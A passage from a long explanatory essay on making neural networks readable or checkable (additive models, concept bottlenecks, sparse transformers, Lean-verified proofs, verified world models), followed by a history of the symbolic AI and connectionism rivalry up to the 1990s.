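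The additive model had learned that asthma lowered the risk, and anyone could see this in its asthma term. It made similar mistakes about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. An engineer could have found the asthma effect in a neural network by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the predictions. But in a neural network the size of the effect could vary with everything else in the record, while in an additive model one graph shows the whole effect.

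Repair is also simple. Suppose a patient's score of 1.2 is the sum of 0.9 for age, 0.7 for low blood pressure and −0.4 for asthma. If a doctor changes the asthma term to zero, this patient's score rises to 1.6, and the scores of patients without asthma stay the same. This edit meets the definition of repair as few edits to a neural network can.

Setting asthma's effect to zero doesn't make the model correct, however. Zero is a guess, because records from hospitals that send asthmatics to intensive care can't show what happens to those who go home. The model may also have assigned part of the effect to a related input such as wheezing, which would need its own correction. People can see the false assumption by reading the model, but they need medical knowledge to correct it.

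### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models suit inputs that already mean something, such as age. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a concept bottleneck model first turns the image into scores for named concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models that first identify concepts in an image and then draw a conclusion from them. They used these models to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. If a model names the wrong species, an engineer can check whether it misjudged a concept or drew the wrong conclusion from correct ones. This is algorithmic debugging with two steps, and it works because people labelled the concepts in the training data.

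A user can also correct a concept and let the model recalculate its answer. For the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the labels in the data, so corrections from a less reliable human expert would reduce the error less. Each correction fixes only one prediction, and the network will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray.

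The main weakness is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose two species both have red wings. The first part of the model could learn to score one 0.91 for "red wings" and the other 0.97, and the second part could use this difference to tell them apart. An engineer would see two correct concepts and no reason for the different answers. If a user then correctly changed both scores to 1, the model could no longer distinguish the species.

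In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues showed that this happens, and that even scores for irrelevant concepts can help a model predict the answer. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept reduces leakage, but it also discards real uncertainty about the concept. Labeling a part of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the part does only what its label describes.

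### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code without imposing any concepts on them. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections has less opportunity to mix several features, as units do in superposition.

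They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do it. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to choose the matching closing mark. The network can still match quotation marks when everything outside the circuit is removed, but not when only the circuit's nodes are removed.

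Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. For instance, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a simple list from a list inside another. (The real values are different.)

Anyone who understands this method can predict two faults. In a longer list, two opening brackets among forty tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should close one bracket instead of two. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model failed as predicted. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

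This is some of the strongest evidence for readable networks. The researchers found faults by examining the mechanism, before seeing any failure, and one of those faults was also present in networks they couldn't read. Repair would take more than correcting a bad weight, because the circuit correctly calculates an average when it should calculate something else.

Even these circuits each took a researcher about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find without a task in mind. On harder tasks, the networks still spread concepts over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary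 networks.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to build leading models this way. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test.

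Guide Labs, an AI company, has taken a less restrictive approach at a larger scale. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that passes much of its activity through concepts, some named and others found during training. The company claims the model performs nearly as well as models trained on several times as much text. But the model also has a path for information that fits none of the concepts, so an engineer can't assume the concepts explain every answer.

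### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people accept opaque models too readily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she calls it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will offend again. It may use more than 130 facts about a person, but a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well.

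Her general argument is that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She adds that people who can read a model notice problems in their data and can correct them, which makes the final system more accurate.

The pneumonia case supports her, although the scores do not show it. The test patients came from hospitals with the same policy on asthma, so the false rule improved a model's score. Correcting the rule could lower the model's score while making it safer.

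For images and language, the evidence is less favourable:

| Task | Readable design | Ordinary rival |
|---|---|---|
| Grading knee X-rays (error) | 0.418, concept bottleneck | 0.441 |
| Naming 200 species of bird (accuracy) | 76–80%, concept bottlenecks | 82.5% |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 70.8%, CRATE | 72.4% |
| Predicting Python code (computation for equal ability) | 100–1,000 units, weight-sparse transformer | 1 unit |

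The knee X-rays fit Rudin's view, probably because doctors already knew which signs determine the grade. For birds, the most accurate bottleneck had its two parts trained together, which also gives them the most opportunity to leak. CRATE loses a little accuracy in exchange for a reason for each layer's arithmetic, but this does not make the layer's content readable.

These results do not refute Rudin's claim, which is strongest for data tables whose columns already have meanings. She told Nautilus that in areas like vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". Her argument that a simple model probably exists is much weaker for language, where nobody has found one with comparable ability.

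Some users will accept a real loss of accuracy for a system they can understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them. But few developers would accept a hundredfold increase in cost for a whole language model. Gao and colleagues suggest accepting it only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception, by training a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model on that behaviour alone.

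## Trained systems that write checkable programs and proofs

Gao and colleagues used a lot of extra computation to get networks that people can partly read. Engineers can avoid that extra computation by leaving a network unreadable and checking what it produces. Suppose a network gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, regardless of how it was found.

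The same arrangement works wherever an explicit procedure can accept or reject a network's proposals. People then have to trust the procedure, but not the network.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step, as Isabelle did for the proof about seL4. If a step fails, Lean reports where, so a model can revise it. The word "sorry" in a Lean file marks a step not yet proved.

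In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing mathematical problems, obtained with an internal version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of the procedure. The model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computation at an earlier model's prices. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz reported that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proofs, doesn't need to check every line of the manuscript, but does need to check that the Lean statements mean what the manuscript claims.

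OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had tried on about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. A computer has checked the logic of those proofs, but not whether the results are new or important. Readers who want to check the other results have only the written arguments.

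A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A proof checker catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. Number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in his field and found a Lean proof for only one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without Lean proofs.

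A correct Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this might ask for two different natural numbers whose difference is 0, expecting none to exist, and the kernel would accept 3 and 5. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection of open problems written in Lean, whose users are asked to report and correct statements that don't match the intended mathematics. People can also guard against this error by settling the statement before a model attempts the proof. The organisers of Lean's public leaderboard review new problems this way, then check submitted proofs automatically.

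A written proof and its Lean version can also fail to match. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result may well be right, but Lean's kernel has not checked the argument in the paper.

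That argument is also hard to learn from. The mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. People may need that understanding to adapt the method to another problem.

### Programs that simulate a game

A network can also write a program for a job instead of doing the job directly. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. Their method has four steps:

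1. An agent plays a few games with random moves and records them.
2. Gemini receives the rules and the records, and writes Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the position after each move, and determine when the game is over and who has won.
3. Another program turns the recorded moves into tests. If the functions fail a test, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code. This continues until every test passes or the budget runs out.
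4. During play, an ordinary search program uses the code to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

This approach beat Gemini's direct play in all five games without hidden information, and did about as well as a search program that had the real rules. Across ten games, including some with hidden cards, it matched or beat Gemini in nine. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the comparison in Connect Four with another language model, and the code won 29–1. Much of the advantage comes from the search, which needs explicit rules.

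The code also makes some faults easy to find and repair. Suppose the Connect Four program doesn't recognise diagonal wins. A test based on a recorded game that ended with a diagonal line will fail, because the program doesn't mark the game as over. The engineer can go straight to the function that decides when the game is over and add the missing check, without changing the function for legal moves. If Gemini played directly and overlooked a diagonal line, the engineer would have no such function to correct.

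Games with complex rules are harder to code correctly. Gemini's code for Gin rummy still failed roughly a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the model. An agent using that code nevertheless played competitively against Gemini itself, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini being very weak at the game.

Even a program that passes every test can lack an important rule. Aguilar Martín studied a game in which the player with more material wins if play reaches a move limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of competently played ones. A program without the rule could pass every test and be right about at least 98% of the positions that the search considered. But an equivalent handmade program won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for an even match.

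Let $r$ be the probability that a random game triggers the missing rule, and $N$ the number of games in the test. The expected harm is then

$$\text{danger} = \text{cost in play} \times (1-r)^N,$$

where the last factor is the chance that no test game triggers the rule. With five random games, as in DeepMind's experiments, that chance is 0.975⁵, or 88%. With a hundred games it is 8%.

Better-chosen tests can help more than extra random ones. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a competently played one exposed the fault. Giving the language models more examples did not lead them to infer the missing rule about material. They wrote rules correctly when the description stated them, so the effective repair was to complete the description.

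### Actions that need approval

A checker can also stand between a network and the equipment it controls. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system of this kind from the company MSBAI. To simulate the air flowing around an aircraft, for example, GURU works as follows:

- A language model translates the engineer's request into records with explicit types and units.
- Trained models propose settings for the simulation.
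- A rules engine checks the proposal against fixed limits, and can use a logic solver when several limits interact. It blocks a proposal with the wrong units, for instance.
- A conventional physics solver runs the simulation, and its results determine whether the proposal worked.

The trained models can't overrule the rules or the solver. But this division of authority is much further developed in some applications than in others:

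| Application | Reported result | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airflow simulation | 74% of 100 attempts reached a stable solution, up from under 1% | Solver and grid checks in use |
| Satellite collision risk | Score of 0.628 out of 1, about level with retrained language models | Orbit calculations decide, but later stages are unfinished |
| Simulated teams of aircraft | Arrivals rose from 14.8% to 60.7% | No verified rule keeps the aircraft apart |
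| Microreactor control | Prototypes in simulation | Approval by validated physics is a research target |

These results mostly measure how useful GURU is, not how many dangerous actions its rules stopped. The most direct evidence for the rules is an earlier experiment on 312 aircraft surfaces. The simulation grid captured 98% of the thin layer of air next to the surface with the symbolic constraints on, and 85% with them off. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that they used an older grid generator and have not repeated the experiment on the current system.

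For a reactor, the planned rules would reject a command if the predicted fuel temperature exceeded its limit. How well such a rule protects the reactor depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues make that prediction an explicit part of the design. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

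- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which property the system must satisfy.
- A verifier provides a proof, a limit on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a network controls the boiler and proposes shutting the valve for two minutes. The pressure is now 9.5 bar, and the specification requires it to stay below 12. According to the world model, shutting the valve raises the pressure by 0.5 to 1 bar a minute. The verifier calculates that the pressure can't exceed 11.5 bar and approves the proposal. It would reject a proposal to shut the valve for three minutes, because the pressure could then reach 12.5 bar.

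If limescale has narrowed the pipes and the pressure actually rises by 1.5 bar a minute, it reaches 12.5 bar after two minutes, even though the verifier made no mistake. Designers can guard against this by allowing for a rise of up to 2 bar a minute, but the verifier would then reject the same proposal even when the pipes are clean. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such caution where feasible, but the less the designers know, the more often it rules out useful actions.

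The main objection is therefore that the difficulty shifts to writing the world model and the specification. A model of a boiler needs only a few equations, but a model for an assistant that answers letters and spends money would have to cover how people respond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research direction but says that suitable world models are still hard to build. Writing them entirely by hand could be as long and laborious as building Cyc. Trained networks might write them instead, but the evidence from games suggests that tests of these models could miss the rare events that matter most.

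The *Singapore Consensus* also suggests having AI systems turn parts of what they have learned into formally verified code. It warns that this will work for only some knowledge. For example, a physicist can usually write down how to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their mother.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop tools for this approach. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a related design called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would generate possible explanations of its observations and use them to estimate probabilities, including how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm. It would block the action if that probability was too high. This could cover harms that nobody can describe exactly in advance, but Scientist AI would itself be a trained network,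 so people would have to trust its estimates, whereas they can check a Lean proof without trusting its author.

### Symbols as an interface

Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that AI is coming to use symbols less for its own reasoning and more for interacting with people. Every model of the world leaves something out, and in Sun's view explicit reasoning makes up for what is missing, so networks with richer models need less of it. Self-driving cars that track everything at a junction might not need traffic lights, but pedestrians still would. Similarly, people need specifications, contracts and regulations to control systems whose internal workings they can't follow.

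Sun warns that valid reasoning within a model can still lead to false conclusions about the real world, as it did for the boiler with limescale. Further reasoning cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the model.

The argument about interfaces fits Lean statements and GURU's rules well. It fits the game programs less well, because explicit rules and search played a large part in choosing moves there, and chose better than the language model alone. Sun offers no measurements showing that this advantage will disappear as networks improve.

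Sun also holds that an explanation doesn't have to match a system's internal computation, as long as it helps people understand, predict and trust the system. Such an explanation may be enough to decide whether to accept an answer, but for diagnosis it has the same weakness as an unfaithful chain of thought. Rejecting a bad proof also doesn't repair the network that produced it.

Length is less of a problem for proofs than for programs. Nobody has to read a million-line Lean proof if the statement and its definitions are short. But a million-line program with tests but no proof may contain rules that no test has triggered, and few people would have time to look for them.

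Some programs that trained systems write can't be checked against known correct answers. DeepMind's method also had Gemini write functions that estimate how good a position is. The recorded games contained no correct values for these estimates, so Lehrach and colleagues generated several functions and chose the best by tournament. This works for games because they have a clear winner and take little compute to replay.

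Avigad (2025) describes in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* a mayor who asks a chatbot to design a bridge. Engineers can audit its calculations of load and cost. But the town must also decide whether to favour lorries or cyclists, and whether the bridge may benefit some residents at the expense of others. The townspeople may not know what they want until they have argued about it, so there is no specification yet to check the design against.

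## The contest between symbolic AI and neural networks up to 2012

A network that writes proofs for a symbolic program to check combines neural networks with symbolic AI, two approaches that were rivals for decades. For about twenty years, symbolic AI received most of the funding and nearly all the textbook coverage. If explicit designs make faults easier to find, this might have influenced which approach people supported.

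### Two research programmes

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists don't accept or reject theories one at a time. They work within research programmes, which he described in these terms:

- The hard core is the set of ideas that people in the programme refuse to give up.
- The protective belt is the set of further assumptions that they change instead when something goes wrong.
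- A programme is progressive while those changes lead to new predictions and some of the predictions come true.
- It is degenerating when the changes only explain away failures that have already happened.

The hard core of symbolic AI was the idea that intelligence consists of building and transforming symbol structures. Newell and Simon later published this idea as the physical symbol system hypothesis. Symbolic AI's belt included particular search methods and ways of storing knowledge. The hard core of connectionism was the idea that intelligence comes from many simple units whose connections change with experience. Its belt included the number of layers and the learning rule.

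Lakatos's terms fit AI imperfectly. He wrote mainly about physics, where a programme succeeds by predicting new facts, but AI researchers also want machines that work. His account also leaves out computing power. A sound idea can look degenerate for thirty years because computers are too slow to try it.

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Newell and Simon already had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook.

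*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) says that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky meant the name "artificial intelligence" to oppose the early connectionism of cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines. But the split was not yet that sharp. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that the Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and that Minsky was invited because he had worked on them.

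### The perceptron and the 1969 theorems

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early network, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. The hardware version had 400 light sensors, and electric motors adjusted its weights. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control". So far, the Navy had demonstrated only a computer that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

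Minsky and Seymour Papert examined such machines mathematically in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The trained part of a perceptron is a unit like those in the boiler alarm, which switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its bias. One task it can't do is exclusive-or, which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$, the task requires:

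- neither input on, unit off: $0 \le b$
- only the first on, unit on: $w_1 > b$
- only the second on, unit on: $w_2 > b$
- both on, unit off: $w_1 + w_2 \le b$

Adding the middle two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2b$. Since $b$ is not negative, $2b$ is at least $b$. No weights can therefore meet all the conditions, because their sum would have to be both greater than $b$ and no greater than $b$.

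A network with a hidden layer can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit switches on if $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, which means at least one input is on, and another switches on if $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, which means both are. The output unit switches on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be unproductive, but they presented this as an intuition for others to test, not as a theorem.

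Many people nevertheless thought the book had settled the matter. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argues that the "official" reading, that the proofs ruled out further progress, resulted from symbolic AI's growing authority and control over resources. Researchers working on the problem could interpret the proofs in several ways.

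The misreading still appeared in 2023, when Zhang's *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* attributed to Minsky and Papert the claim that perceptrons could not compute exclusive-or "even with multiple layers", although the network above does so. Papert (1988), for his part, complained that the standard history of connectionism gave him a role in "a romantic story" with the air of a fairy tale.

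Olazaran is persuasive about how people used the theorems, but he assumes from the start that technical superiority can't explain why a controversy ends, because the controversy is what decides which side is superior. Researchers also faced a technical obstacle, since they had no widely known and effective way to train hidden units. In Lakatos's terms, Minsky and Papert had refuted part of the protective belt, the single trained layer, and connectionists had nothing ready to replace it.

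Funders had begun to favour symbolic AI before the book appeared. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1964 and 1974 a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Joseph Licklider, who ran the relevant office at ARPA, justified symbolic projects by their possible military uses. Minsky and Papert disliked the "romantic atmosphere" around self-organising machines and wanted a mathematical account of what such machines could do. This was the closest the dispute came to the subject of opacity, but their concern was the limits of perceptrons rather than how to find a fault in one.

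### From Lighthill to expert systems

Symbolic AI soon had trouble of its own. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on the field for Britain's Science Research Council. One of his main objections was combinatorial explosion. A program with ten choices at each step has 100,000 possible plans of five steps but a million billion of fifteen. Methods that worked on small puzzles therefore could not be expected to work on realistic problems. The report contributed to cuts in British funding.

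Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI. Cardon and colleagues describe a first "AI winter" that stalled both camps. Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that this winter never happened and that the community of AI researchers grew steadily throughout the decade. In both accounts, critics complained of unkept promises. Programs that had failed to translate Russian or guide robots outside the laboratory lost their funding, even though people could read them.

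Symbolic researchers responded by changing their programme's protective belt, putting less effort into general reasoning and more into specialised knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. For a time this was progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it predicted successes in new fields and some followed, including MYCIN.

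Expert systems were easier to build because developers could trace a mistake back through the rules, as they did with MYCIN. But Feigenbaum and the new companies sold the systems mainly as a replacement for scarce and expensive experts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Governments joined in, mostly from fear of Japan, which had announced a large "Fifth Generation" computing project. In 1983 DARPA, as ARPA was now called, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, put the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA persuaded Congress to support the programme by promising military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

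At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott sketched a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. Much of this came true:

- In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI winter*. These were costly workstations built for AI programs by firms such as Symbolics, one of those that Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, studied.
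- At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle.
- Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

Upkeep was a large part of the reason. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If the company's own figure for savings was right, they were worth the expense, because the systems saved about $680,000 for each of these staff. But few other firms had a task as valuable as configuring VAX computers, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

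Writing in Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from university prototypes to start-ups in these years. The databases became standard because ordinary companies could use them without a team of specialists. The cost of repair therefore hurt adoption of the theory-based systems, because customers could read the rules but couldn't afford to keep them correct.

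### Back-propagation and the past tense

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, which uses the error at a network's output to calculate how to adjust the weights of its hidden units. Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had found the method earlier, but now it attracted attention. The same year Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They avoided "connectionism" in the title because the word had a bad reputation.

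Back-propagation replaced the auxiliary assumptions of connectionism that Minsky and Papert had refuted and left its core assumptions unchanged. It also let connectionists make new predictions, such as that networks could learn aspects of language that seemed to require rules.

Children learning the English past tense often say "came" correctly, then start to say "comed", and later return to "came". Psychologists had taken "comed" as evidence that children discover a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to reproduce this sequence of forms in a network that contained no rule.

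Their network had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. It represented a word by its sounds in groups of three, so that "came" consisted of start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end, and it broke these groups down into features of the sounds. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 more, about four fifths regular. The network got the irregular verbs right at first, began to add "-ed" to them after the new verbs were added, and gradually relearned the correct forms.

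Steven Pinker and Alan Prince answered in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They made several objections, each aimed at a particular choice in the design:

- The training schedule produced the childlike errors. They began when the share of regular verbs suddenly jumped, and records of children's speech show no such jump.
- The network received only the sound of a verb, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. English speakers say "rang" and "wrung".
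- The groups of three sounds can't distinguish some words. In an Australian language, *algal* and *algalgal* are different words made of exactly the same groups.
- The network did poorly on verbs it had not seen. It got about a third of the new regular ones wrong, and for "mail" it produced "membled".

Pinker and Prince could diagnose Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network because they had a theory of the task. Linguists knew what a past tense depends on, and Rumelhart and McClelland had chosen the network's representation by hand, so Pinker and Prince could compare the two without interpreting any of the 211,600 weights.

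But their best objections applied to one model, not to connectionism in general. Later researchers kept the connectionist approach and added hidden layers, better representations of sound and more gradual training. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a modern network overcame most of the 1988 criticisms. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that such networks still did not fully match people's answers on made-up verbs, and that the match varied when they retrained the same design from different starting weights. Pinker kept his central claim that people use rules, but came to hold that they store irregular verbs in an associative memory, rather like a network, and use a rule for the rest.

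### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in 1988. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". There are no people who can understand only one of them.
2. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as $I(a,b,c)$, a relation with three places. A system that can build this can also build $I(b,c,a)$, unless a designer adds a special restriction to prevent it.
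3. A network can represent the two sentences by unrelated patterns of activity, so being a network gives it no reason to handle both.
4. Connectionism therefore fails to explain a basic fact about minds. At best it describes how brains carry out symbolic processes.

The argument is about psychology, but it also matters for engineering. If a system is systematic by design, a successful test on one sentence is evidence that the system can handle every rearrangement of that sentence. If one rearrangement fails, the engineer can look for the restriction that caused the failure.

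Paul Smolensky accepted that symbolic systems get systematicity almost for free and that networks don't. He replied that designers can build it into a network by giving each word a list of numbers called a filler, $f$, and each grammatical position a list called a role, $r$. The activity for "John saw Mary" then includes

$$S = f_{\text{John}}\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top} + f_{\text{Mary}}\, r_{\text{object}}^{\top}.$$

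Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6). To represent "John saw Mary", the outer product of John and the subject role is added to that of Mary and the object role. The sum is a grid with 0.6 and 0.8 in the first row and 0.8 and −0.6 in the second. No single number stands for John or for the subject, but multiplying the grid by the subject role gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48), or (1, 0), which is John. Swapping John and Mary gives "Mary saw John", so a network that can form the first pattern can form the second.

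Someone who knows the roles can read such a network exactly, even though its individual units have no clear meaning. Fodor and his allies objected that a designer had put the structure in, so the explanation still came from the symbolic theory. This objection has some force against connectionism as a theory of mind, but it matters less to an engineer, who only needs the structure to be there.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have answered the challenge by training alone. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages in which made-up words stood for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the published network on new expressions in the same kind of language. Of 100 random expressions, it always interpreted 51 correctly, whichever words and colours they used, and always got 25 wrong. It could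 repeat a disc two to eight times, as in its training, but not once or nine times.

One of their results shows how a lack of systematicity can make diagnosis harder. On a single type of expression, the network was right 62% of the time when it had to generalise to the colour green, and 16% when it had to generalise to yellow. In a symbolic program, colour would make no difference unless some rule mentioned it, so an engineer could look for that rule, but the network has no such rule to find.

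Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new expressions, so they can't say how much better people would do. They tested only small networks of one kind, mainly the published one and several they trained on different mixes of rules. They mention that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but current models are far more capable than that 2023 model. Language models now handle rearranged sentences routinely, and some write long proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. This is strong evidence that networks can behave systematically over a wide range.

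As Goodale and Mascarenhas insist, showing that a network can behave this way doesn't answer the original question. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why a network must behave this way, and never denied that one could. Without an answer, an engineer whose model has handled a thousand rearrangements correctly still has no principle for predicting which others it will fail on.

### The count of citations, and the bargain over intelligibility

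To compare symbolic AI with connectionism, Cardon and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for terms such as "expert system" and "perceptron". They collected 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications, then compared the citations in each group from 1935 to 2005. Connectionism led in the early years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism again from the mid-1990s.

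The last date is surprising, because the same study describes 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time for neural networks, when conferences refused papers and funding was scarce. The ratio could have risen because expert systems were declining fast. The search terms would also have included papers by engineers who used small networks as a tool and had no stake in the argument. Citations measure influence on other authors, not money or prestige.

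The pattern in textbooks was similar, but the delay was longer. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave neural networks one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 textbook and paid more attention to probability. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he had presented in a 1988 book, were a third approach that attracted researchers from both camps. Human experts could define the relationships in them explicitly, and the networks handled uncertainty better than MYCIN's certainty factors.

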